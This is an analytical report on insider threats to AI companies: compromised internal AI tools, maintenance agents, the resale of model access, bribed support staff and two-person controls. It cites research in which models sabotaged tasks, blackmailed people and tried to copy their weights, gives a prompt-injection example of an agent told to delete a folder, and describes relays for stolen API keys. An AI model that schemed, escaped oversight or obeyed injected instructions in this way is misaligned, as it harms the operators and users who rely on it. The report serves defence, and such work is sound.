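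Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element of the Binance hack. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager (a program that installs other software), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. In his view, most cybersecurity experts have been asking what hackers can do with AI models, and few have considered how hackers can use companies' AI tools.

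Segal is right about the old steps, and his point may also apply to the new one. An ordinary administration tool with access to the same systems might have been just as useful to the hackers. The danger of an internal AI tool comes largely from its permissions, which a company can restrict without knowing how capable the model is.

The theft also shows why hiding secrets is not enough. In an early statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance said it had found no evidence that anyone had leaked the wallets' private keys. The hackers had apparently reached a service that could submit withdrawals, so they could use the keys without seeing them. An engineer with a debugging console for a live agent could likewise have it use credentials that the engineer cannot see.

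Short-lived credentials might have slowed the hackers. If they took the credentials on 20 October, a one-hour limit would have forced them to steal new ones before the 29th. They might have managed that, since they controlled the developers' systems. Limiting what the credentials could deploy would probably have helped more.

After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and revoked credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Companies start revoking credentials only when somebody realises there is a problem, and Segal points out that an engineer who has run a suspicious coding test has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He doesn't claim this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise not to punish such reports, and that people run unfamiliar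 code only on a disposable virtual machine. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but neither recommendation requires buying it.

### AI agents as maintainers

A company can also give the repair work to an agent, which might read error logs, restart servers and propose code fixes. Such an agent needs privileged access, and the company has to decide whether to treat it as a tool or as a member of staff.

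Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that AI models should be treated as insiders. They write about government agencies, but their reasoning also applies to companies. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and harm caused, deliberately or by accident, by whoever has that access. A model with access to an agency's systems can meet both conditions whether or not it has intentions. But most official rules on insiders apply only to "a person", so the monitoring and reviews that cover a human administrator may not cover a model doing the same work.

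In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, blackmailed people and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in artificial tests doesn't necessarily occur in real use, though they cite occasional odd behaviour in deployment too. Models also make mistakes, and a maintenance agent that deletes the wrong server by accident does as much damage as one that does so deliberately. That is reason enough to restrict its access, whatever one thinks of the tests.

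The paper recommends testing a model in the specific setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and deciding beforehand which behaviour would make it lose its access. These are sensible rules for a maintenance agent. But the paper goes too far when it calls the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable", because several differences between them affect which controls work.

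Fear of prison or of losing a career may deter an engineer from misusing access, and a manager can talk to an engineer who seems resentful. Neither safeguard has an obvious equivalent for a model. But a company can test a model in the same awkward situation 10,000 times before giving it any access, which no employee would tolerate.

A second copy of a model is a poor substitute for a second person when reviewing changes, because copies also share the model's faults. If two engineers each have a 1 per cent chance of approving a harmful change, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve it is 0.01 per cent. Two copies of a model with the same 1 per cent error rate may well make the same mistake on the same evidence, so the chance that both approve the change could stay close to 1 per cent.

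For maintenance, the most important difference between an agent and a human engineer is that the agent may follow instructions in the material it reads. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a mailbox and finds a message telling it to delete a project folder to clear the cache. A human engineer would probably ignore or report such a message. Error logs and transcripts contain a lot of text from users, so anyone who can use the service can write something that the agent repairing it will read. The company can therefore let an agent that reads customers' text describe the fault and suggest a correction, but it shouldn't give that agent credentials to change the live system.

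Narrow access is easier to impose on an agent than on a person, because an agent doesn't tire of requesting permission. A company can issue an agent a credential that covers a single command and expires within a minute, a restriction that would drive a human engineer to look for shortcuts. The tighter limits are necessary because an agent can run thousands of commands in a two-hour session, when a person would have time for one repair.

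The company must also be able to take back control from a maintenance agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, who denied the city administrative control over parts of it. An agent could cause a similar lockout with one mistake in a settings file. At least two people should therefore hold administrator accounts that the agent can't change, on a system it doesn't maintain.

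## Support staff and contractors who sell or lend access

A support agent can sell access to a model without taking anything out of the company. The buyer sends questions and gets answers like any other customer, so a cap on outgoing data doesn't block them. The buyer also doesn't need GPUs, because the model runs on the AI company's servers, whereas someone who steals the weights has to find machines that can run them.

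Selling access can also bring in money for longer than selling a stolen copy of the weights. A buyer can resell the weights and undercut the thief, and the copy goes out of date when the company releases a better model. An insider who sells access can charge several buyers every month and offer them each new version. Many of the people who could do this earn very little. Technology companies often outsource customer support to firms in low-wage countries, where agents report to the contractor's managers and may never meet the technology company's security team.

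Because the company can revoke access, unlike a stolen copy, the harm depends largely on how soon it notices.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. It offered the model to about 50 organisations for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using Mythos since the day it was announced.

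One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up, to locate the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models.

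Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The contractor's role, the guess, the same-day timing and the claim that the group avoided cybersecurity tasks all rest on Bloomberg's reporting, which drew on a source familiar with the matter, along with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence of how they got in or what they had done with it.

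A correct guess should not have been enough to get access. If Bloomberg's account is right, the server may have accepted a login issued for other work without checking whether its owner was allowed to use Mythos. Bloomberg's source also said the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the contractor's employee may have had permission to test Mythos, in which case the mistake was letting the login work for other people. Bloomberg reported no payment, so this looks more like lending access than selling it.

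Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told him that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had legitimate access and that a leak "was bound to happen". With that many people, a leak is likely even if each person is very unlikely to cause one. If 5,000 people have access and each has a 1-in-5,000 chance of lending it to someone, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but one Discord group with a contractor's login is hardly evidence of that.

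Anthropic does not seem to have published the outcome of its investigation. It has since disclosed a different problem with an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests built by that partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Nobody sold or lent access in these cases, but they show how much an AI company relies on settings in an environment it doesn't run. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, and the company later widened the search to 481 million.

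### Bribes at Coinbase and AT&T

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' records. The records helped criminals pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their money, but weren't enough to open Coinbase's vaults. Some of the agents worked in the Indian city of Indore for TaskUs, an American outsourcing firm. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) puts these agents' pay at $500 to $700 a month.

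*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a class-action complaint against TaskUs. The complaint alleges that agents received bribes of $200 for each picture of a customer's account, and that one agent sometimes took 200 pictures a day. It also alleges that team leaders and managers were involved and that the thefts ran from September 2024 to January 2025. Coinbase dates the breach to December. TaskUs calls the allegations entirely without merit and says it found only two employees who stole data.

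On these figures, three pictures earned an agent about a month's pay, and 200 pictures in a day earned five to seven years' pay. But the complaint's numbers are hard to reconcile. CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named* reports the complaint's estimate that the bribes came to at least $500,000, which would buy 2,500 pictures. The agent's phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers, and one picture of each would have cost $2 million. Either the bribes totaled much more than $500,000 or the hackers didn't pay for every picture.

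The AT&T case is better documented because it ended in a guilty plea. AT&T subsidised its phones or sold them in instalments, and locked them to its network. In 2012 Muhammad Fahd used a false name on Facebook to approach an employee at an AT&T call centre near Seattle, and offered money for unlocking phones that weren't eligible. He told the workers he recruited to set up fake businesses and write invoices to explain their income. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019) reports that he paid some early recruits to find others, and allegedly paid one insider $428,500 over five years. AP's *Man sentenced to 12 years in $200 million phone-fraud scheme* reports that three workers were paid $922,000 in total.

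AT&T introduced a new system in the spring of 2013 that made unlocking phones harder, and it dismissed some of the bribed staff. But its call-centre staff could still install software on its computers. Fahd then hired a software developer, and the remaining insiders installed malware that captured details of AT&T's systems and their colleagues' logins. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, the developer used this information to build tools that let Fahd unlock phones from Pakistan.

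| | Coinbase | AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| What the insiders sold | Pictures of customers' records | Unlocked phones, then remote access |
| Duration of the bribery | About four months, as alleged | 2012 to 2017 |
| Total bribes | At least $500,000, as alleged | More than $1 million |
| Customers or phones affected | More than 69,000 customers | 1,900,033 phones |
| Bribe for each | At least $7 | At least 53 cents |
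| Company's loss | $180 million to $400 million, as estimated | $201.5 million |
| Loss for each dollar of bribes | At most $360 to $800 | At most $201 |

The AT&T bribe total comes from The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*. The Coinbase ratio is probably too high, because hackers also recruited staff at other outsourcing firms, and the complaint against TaskUs may leave out their bribes. But even if the hackers had paid $200 for each of the 69,000 customers, or $13.8 million in total, Coinbase would still have lost at least $13 for every dollar paid in bribes.

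The buyer's profit is harder to estimate than the company's loss. If Fahd had charged phone owners only $5 each, he would have taken in $9.5 million. The Coinbase hackers demanded $20 million to keep quiet, 40 times the minimum allegedly paid in bribes. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information. The hackers could still profit from fraud, since $20,000 tricked out of one customer would pay for 100 pictures at $200 each.

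With margins like these, higher wages can't solve the problem. Doubling a $600 monthly salary would cost the employer another $600 a month for every agent, while the hackers could match the increase by buying three more pictures from the one agent they had recruited.

### What a buyer would pay for access to a model

An insider who wants to sell access to an AI model can find an existing market. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139, which collected credentials that customers had exposed in public sources. The group's creators wrote tools for abusing AI services. Its providers adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels. The users then made forbidden images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

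The sellers ran relay servers that took each buyer's request, added a stolen key, and forwarded it to the AI service. The buyer never saw the key, and the request appeared to come from a customer's account. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) says that some of the relays also worked with other companies' AI services, and that the defendants made thousands of harmful images through Microsoft's. According to an anonymous tip to Microsoft's lawyers, one relay had more than 3,500 users.

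Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website the group depended on, and some members began to blame each other. Other sellers are still in business, and their prices are low:

- Poison Claude, an underground site, charges 5 to 15 per cent of the official price and fills its pool with accounts that exploit free sign-up credits, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*.
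- Resellers reportedly offer Claude to developers in China, where it isn't officially available, for as little as 10 per cent of the usual price, as *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes.
- A site called silver.inc sold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 per cent off, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*.

These prices give a rough idea of what a bribe for ordinary access would be worth. Suppose a support agent adds $10,000 of free usage to an account, and a reseller sells it at 10 per cent of the official price, for $1,000. If they split the money equally, the agent would get $500, about a month's pay at the lower end of the TaskUs range. The agent might well be tempted, but the reseller has little reason to offer a bribe, because it can get exposed keys and free credits for almost nothing.

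Bribery makes more sense for access that nobody can buy openly, such as a model on restricted release, a version without safety filters, or a usage limit high enough for distillation. A buyer may value such access very highly. A gang that hoped a restricted model would help it match the October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance could offer an evaluator $1 million, which is less than 0.02 per cent of that sum. An AI company should therefore put its strictest controls on the few people who can grant or use these kinds of access, even if its call centre employs far more people.

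### Making access harder to lend and less useful to buy

Each account should belong to one person and work only on one managed device. The device stores a secret key in a chip that does not release it, and the server rejects any login not signed with that key. Someone on Discord who has a contractor's password still can't log in. The contractor could relay outsiders' requests through the device, as Storm-2139 did through its servers, so the company should also block unapproved software and look for accounts with several unrelated conversations running at once. The same rules should cover the tokens that AI agents use, which staff can lend as easily as a password.

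Support tools should show an agent one customer at a time. The system assigns a ticket, opens that customer's record and closes the record when the work is done, and the agent has no general search box. Coinbase had caught agents "accessing data without business need" in earlier months and dismissed them, according to a regulatory filing quoted in Value The Markets' *Coinbase said cyber crooks stole customer information*. A tool tied to tickets would have blocked most such lookups. Assigning tickets at random also makes it harder for a buyer to get something done to a particular account, such as lifting a ban. If one of 226 agents is corrupt, any given request has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching that agent.

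If a company limits how many customer records a support agent can open each day, a large theft requires more accomplices. Over 85 working days, an agent who can open 200 records a day could copy 17,000, so about four agents could copy the records of 69,000 customers. With a limit of 30 a day, the hackers would need about 27 agents. If each person they approach has a 10 per cent chance of reporting them, the chance that nobody reports them falls from 66 per cent with four agents to 6 per cent with 27. Agents need a way to report directly to the AI company, because their team leader may be part of the scheme.

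The limit does little to reduce the temptation, since an agent who sells three pictures a month still doubles their pay. The company can make each picture less valuable by hiding whatever the agent doesn't need. For instance, an agent can confirm a customer's identity by typing in the digits the customer reads out and letting the system check them. Caps on outgoing data and disabled ports don't stop an agent from photographing the screen with a phone, but a faint pattern on the screen with the agent's name and the time can show who took a picture.

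For restricted models, the server should check on every request whether the account may use the model. A long random address is a useful extra, since 128 random bits give about 3.4 × 10^38 possible addresses, too many to guess. But people copy addresses into emails and logs, so an address won't stay secret for long. The server should also give an unauthorised account the same error whether or not a model exists at the address. Otherwise, outsiders can find unreleased models by trying names.

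The contract has to let the AI company act on what it finds. It should require the vendor and its subcontractors to name everyone with access, report a suspected breach the same day and hand over their logs. Coinbase and TaskUs still publicly disagree about who took part, which is a good reason to settle the right to evidence beforehand.

The company should be able to suspend one person, or a whole vendor, within minutes and without asking the vendor first. Suspension has to end open sessions as well as block new logins. The Mythos group reportedly had two weeks of use, and cutting them off within an hour of the first odd request would have prevented nearly all of it. Suspending a whole vendor is only realistic if someone else can take over the work. TaskUs dismissed 226 people from its Indore centre, and a company with no other support staff might hesitate to lose that many at once.

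### What tighter rules cost outside evaluators

Evaluators are outside specialists who test whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards fail. They pose a harder problem than support agents because they often need the same access a buyer would want. They may have to test a model without its safety filters to find out whether it can help someone build a weapon. Some also need to examine the weights or retrain the model.

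*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, weighs this access against its risks, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It describes three levels of access. Black-box access only lets evaluators ask questions and read answers, grey-box access includes some of the model's internals, and white-box access includes all of them. Black-box tests are the easiest to secure, but evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs and may misjudge why the model gave an answer.

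The report rates each kind of access against each kind of risk. It rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous and permission to ask the model questions as among the least. This ranking is sensible for protecting weights, but it can mislead for a model like Mythos. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what it could do for anyone who asked, so an outsider needed only black-box access to misuse it. The report describes its ratings as indicative and open to reclassification, and a company should raise the rating for black-box access to any model it considers too dangerous to release.

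Strict security can leave independent evaluators with too little access and time. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to giving these evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, but doesn't define "sufficient", so a company can cite security to justify giving very little. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found some major companies giving outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. If evaluators have four weeks before a release and spend the first waiting for accounts and devices, they lose a quarter of their testing time, and a dangerous fault may reach the public undetected.

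Some rules hamper the work much more than others. Named accounts barely hamper an evaluator, and neither do hardware keys and logins that expire automatically, both of which Hurel and colleagues recommend. A limit on the number of questions suits a support agent but could ruin an evaluation that depends on thousands of automated tests. Evaluators instead need limits on which models they can reach and where they work. For white-box tests, the report suggests environments that don't allow anyone to export data. The evaluator can then examine everything on the company's machines and take away findings that both sides have checked, but not the weights.

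The report also recommends assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. This is reasonable for white-box work, but a small university team may be unable to afford the same safeguards as a large testing firm. An AI company that wants independent criticism should lend such teams secured laptops, which cost a few thousand dollars each. Otherwise, only evaluators that can afford to meet its security rules will be able to work with it.

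Rapid cut-off is the rule most open to abuse, because a company could use it to silence an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. The contract could let the company suspend a login immediately but require it to restore access within two working days, unless it shows evidence of misuse to a third party that both sides chose in advance.

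## Requiring a second person for sensitive work

A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve or witness an action before it takes effect. Companies use such rules where one person could do serious harm alone, for example by releasing a new system prompt or unlocking the model weights. The rule protects against a dishonest employee or a thief with one stolen password, but only if the second person understands the work and can stop it.

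### Four ways to involve a second person

In joint action, neither person can finish the task without the other, as with a safe that needs two keys. With prior approval, one person does the work after a colleague has agreed to it. An escort watches an outsider work and steps in if something looks wrong. In a review, a colleague checks the work afterwards. This last isn't strictly a two-person rule, because the action has already taken effect, but sometimes nothing else is fast enough.

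| Task | Best arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving weights out of the protected store | Joint action | The company can't recall a stolen copy |
| Changing a system prompt or filter | Prior approval | A colleague can read the change in minutes, and the company can reverse it |
| Repairing hardware | Escort, after wiping the machine | Software can't stop someone from plugging in a device |
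| Restoring service in an emergency | Later review | Waiting could do more harm than the access |

If a company required two people to act together on every task, even restarting a server would occupy both of them. Staff rarely move model weights, so a delay of a few hours does little harm. Engineers may change prompts and settings dozens of times a day, so they need a quicker check.

### How software can enforce approval

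A written rule doesn't stop someone who ignores it. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a collection of security failures compiled for managers of nuclear sites, warn that staff bend rules to meet deadlines, save effort or oblige friends. The company therefore needs a system that refuses to act until two people have agreed. For a transfer of weights to a new data centre, it could work like this:

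1. An engineer logs in with a hardware security key and enters which file to move, where and why. The system adds the file's hash.
2. The system picks an approver from another team. It never accepts the engineer's own second account.
3. The approver reads the request on a separate device and signs it with their own key. The signature covers the file, the destination and the expiry time, so the engineer can't change any of them afterwards.
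4. A transfer service checks both signatures and makes the copy itself. The engineer never holds a credential that can read the weights.
5. The approval expires after one use.

A two-person rule usually fails because one person can both make and approve a request. An engineer who can reset the approver's login can approve their own request, and so can an administrator who can add a name to the list of approvers or lower the number of required signatures from two to one. Changes to the approval system should therefore also need two signatures, and nobody who submits requests should manage approvers' accounts.

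The company can also build the rule into the encryption. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among three people so that any two can recover it, but one alone learns nothing. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Each person gets one point on the line, with heights of 10, 13 and 16 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, which is its height at *x* = 0. One person alone can't, because a line through a single point could have any height there. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a single point reveals nothing about the key, including its size.

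The third share is a spare, in case one of the holders leaves or falls ill. If two holders combine their shares on a laptop, the laptop's owner can save the whole key and use it alone from then on. The holders should combine their shares only inside a hardware security module, so that nobody can copy the key.

### The chance that both people are corrupt

Suppose 1 per cent of staff are corrupt and would submit a harmful request if they could. If the company pairs people at random and one person's honesty is unrelated to another's, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, so requiring a second person makes the harm a hundred times less likely.

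Colleagues are rarely fully independent, since they may share a grievance, a manager or a recruiter. If each has a probability *p* of being corrupt and the correlation between them is *r*, the chance that both are corrupt is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0 means no connection, and 1 means that both are corrupt or neither is. With *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, the chance is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.11 per cent. This is about 11 times the chance for two independent colleagues, even though the correlation is fairly weak.

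Nobody knows the correlation for AI companies. A value of 0.1 means a corrupt employee's partner is also corrupt about 11 per cent of the time. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes in which about 10 per cent involved a conspiracy of insiders. This suggests 0.1 is not a wild guess, although the measures differ because conspirators choose each other. They also cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most rated a single insider a highly credible threat and none gave that rating to several insiders working together.

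A corrupt requester who can choose among 20 approvers needs only one of them to be corrupt. If each approver independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, the requester's chance of getting a corrupt approval is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. This assumes that the requester can tell who is corrupt, which is hard to find out without risking a report to the security team.

| Arrangement | Chance that a random employee is corrupt and gets a harmful request through |
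|---|---|
| No second person | 1% |
| Random, independent approver | 0.01% |
| Approver with a correlation of 0.1 | 0.11% |
| Requester chooses among 20 independent approvers | 0.18% |
| Random approver who misses 30% of harmful requests | 0.31% |

The last row has the highest figure of any arrangement with a second person, although nearly all the approvers in it are honest. If an honest approver misses 30 per cent of harmful requests, it hardly matters whether 1 per cent or 2 per cent of approvers are corrupt. A company that worries about collusion should first check whether its approvers read the requests they approve.

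Random assignment prevents requesters from choosing their approver only if they can't cancel and try again. Someone who resubmits a request until it has reached 20 different approvers has the same 18 per cent chance as before. The system should send a repeated request to the original approver, or at least show the new approver the name of the person who turned it down.

A small pool of approvers is safer when people can choose who approves their request. With five approvers instead of 20, the chance that at least one is corrupt falls to about 5 per cent. When approvers are assigned at random, the chance of drawing someone who was already corrupt is 1 per cent whatever the pool's size. But a very small pool can help a requester who recruits an accomplice, because a request would reach that accomplice one time in four with a pool of four, compared with one time in 20 with a pool of 20. Around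 ten qualified approvers seems a reasonable compromise for most companies, since a larger pool also gives a thief more logins to steal.

Choosing an approver from a separate team reduces the correlation between requester and approver, but someone from a distant team may not understand the request. The best approver usually comes from a team that does similar work under a different manager.

The assassination of Indira Gandhi shows the danger of people choosing their partners. Two of the Indian prime minister's own bodyguards shot her in October 1984. Scott Sagan said in CISAC's panel discussion *Insider Threats* (2017) that the two had conspired to serve on the same detail. Assigning guards to shifts at random would have made that much harder.

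Random assignment can also protect honest staff from coercion. At Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, two managers had to work together to open the vault. Bunn and Sagan recount that in 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced both managers to help and took £26 million. If the bank had drawn two managers from a group of ten each morning, thieves who had already kidnapped two managers' families would have had a 1 in 45 chance of having chosen the right pair.

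### Sagan's warning about adding more people

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding more people does not necessarily improve security. The article examined the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that every new guard might be the insider, and that guards make less effort when they expect a colleague to step in, which he called social shirking. People who feel well protected may also take more risks. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

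Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had assumed his figures, because no public data existed on how strongly guards affect one another. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard instead. Working out the chance that at least one guard succeeds gives very different results:

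| Guards | Sagan's example | Multiplying by 0.85 | Multiplying by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three versions, even Sagan's. They disagree only from the third guard on. The same arithmetic applies to approvals, where any one person can stop a bad request. This supports requiring a second signature for sensitive work, but a company that wants four signatures should first check that the later signers still read the request.

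Sagan's point about insiders among the guards also applies to the number of people who may approve a request, since ten more possible approvers give a corrupt requester ten more people to try. It doesn't apply to the number of approvals required, because the requester has to get past each additional approver.

Bunn also pointed out that a small guard force may have too few people for a two-person rule, so adding guards can make one possible. He noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarises other replies. Yellman thought Sagan had overstated the pitfalls, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was to make people feel safe.

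Ghaffarzadegan then built a computer simulation of a guard force. In the simulation, infiltration by insiders made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Risk-taking did no damage by itself but left the system more exposed to infiltrators. Because the simulation uses Sagan's assumptions, it is stronger evidence that his argument is consistent than that real guards behave this way. Bunn suggested collecting data from exercises with mock attackers. An AI company can do much the same by slipping harmless but improper requests into the approval queue and counting how many are approved.

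Workload probably matters more than any of this, because approvers with too many requests stop reading them. Bunn and Sagan quote an estimate that at least 30 per cent of a large organisation's security rules are pointless, ineffective or harmful. Dropping approvals that protect nothing of value would give approvers more time for the rest.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used American "digital escorts" to supervise engineers who helped maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems, though the escorts often couldn't understand the engineers' work. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that some of these engineers were in China. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft's workforce is global. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal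 officials, said those officials had raised the idea of hiring Americans to maintain the system directly. He thought this would cost too much, and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

When a system needed work, an engineer in China filed a ticket and an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system with little inspection.

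One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China. It advertised the job starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a security clearance, but particular technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea.

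NIST's guidance on maintenance at government sites already required escorts to be fully cleared, authorised and "technically qualified". Microsoft's escorts had the clearance but often lacked the skill to understand the commands they entered for engineers who had no direct access. If an escort pastes in whatever the engineer sends, the engineer is in effect working alone. Erickson said the arrangement couldn't stop foreign developers from doing bad things and merely provided "a recording and a witness". That may deter some people and would help an investigation, but it is much weaker than a check by someone who understands the work.

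Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts received training in protecting data and in the commands they used. It also pointed to automated code reviews and to an internal approval process called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States reviews requests. Erickson added that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. These safeguards may well have stopped some attacks, but Microsoft wouldn't explain in detail how Lockbox worked, so outsiders can't judge how much the safeguards made up for the escorts' lack of expertise.

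ProPublica found no proven attack through an escorted session and wrote that it was difficult to know whether one had ever happened. The case is therefore strong evidence that the control was weak, but not that the weakness led to theft or sabotage. People involved had warned Microsoft about the weakness for years. A former Insight Global contractor also complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024, but the inspector general's office passed his complaint to management and closed the case.

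Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan the company had submitted in February 2025. The plan described escorts for "non-screened personnel" but omitted that these people included foreigners working abroad and that the escorts could be a staffing firm's contractors. A customer checking a cloud provider's escorts should ask where the escorted people work, who employs the escorts and what the escorts know about the systems.

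Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work within days of the first report. It had used a similar arrangement elsewhere in the government, including parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and said it would take similar steps there. Amazon Web Services and Oracle told ProPublica that they used no staff in China to support federal customers, and Google said it had no escort programme.

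In September 2025, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon tightened its rules so that only people from "non-adversarial countries" may work on its cloud systems, and escorts must be technically qualified in the system they give access to. The provider must also log who the escort and the escorted person were, the countries they came from, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

Requiring qualified escorts addresses the main flaw, but it is expensive. Fifty escorts who each work 2,000 hours a year cost $1.8 million at $18 an hour and would cost $9 million at $90 an hour, a plausible rate for experienced engineers. Even then, few people could master every system, and the Insight Global escort said the work varied too widely for anyone to be fully trained in it.

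An AI company can reduce the skill an escort needs by having a qualified colleague read and sign the diagnostic script before a vendor's engineer starts work on an inference server. The server runs only signed scripts, so the escort doesn't have to understand the code and can concentrate on what the engineer plugs in. When a fault requires improvisation, the escort still needs to know the system.

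### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) made the best-known attempt to impose a two-person rule on system administrators. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked for the agency in Hawaii, gave journalists secret documents about its surveillance programmes. The Department of Defense Inspector General estimated that he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

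That July the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that administrators like Snowden would need another administrator present to access or move key information. The agency also locked the server rooms that held such data and required two people to enter. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, said this came too late and recalled the case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who spied for the Soviet Union. Alexander said the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA* reports that he acknowledged some of them had only one administrator, which left nobody on site to act as the second person.

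Three years later, the inspector general audited seven of the 40 measures that the NSA had introduced after the leak. The agency had only partly implemented the two-person rule for data centres and machine rooms. The auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside the rooms at three of the four sites they visited. Two people can enter a room together but work in different aisles, and each can then open any unlocked rack without the other noticing. An AI company should therefore lock each rack separately and release only the key for the machine that needs repair.

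The NSA had also promised to cut the number of people with privileged access, but it didn't know how many people had it. It removed access from some and made them reapply, then treated the resulting total as a reduction. The number rose steadily afterwards. The agency told the auditors that it had acted quickly because the threat was urgent, and that its layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk.

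The NSA's inspector general found in 2018 that data centres and equipment rooms still lacked proper two-person controls, according to Naked Security's *NSA hasn’t closed security windows Snowden climbed through*. ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019) describes a later report, covering October 2018 to March 2019, that made the same finding.

We can't tell from this whether the rule prevented a leak. The agency would be unlikely to disclose thefts it had stopped, and the 2016 audit is heavily redacted. But almost six years after Alexander's announcement, one of the world's most security-conscious organisations still hadn't fully introduced the rule. An AI company with a few dozen sites has a much easier task, but it should still be wary of assuming the rule is fully in place just because it has written the policy and fitted the locks.

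### Anthropic's two-party control

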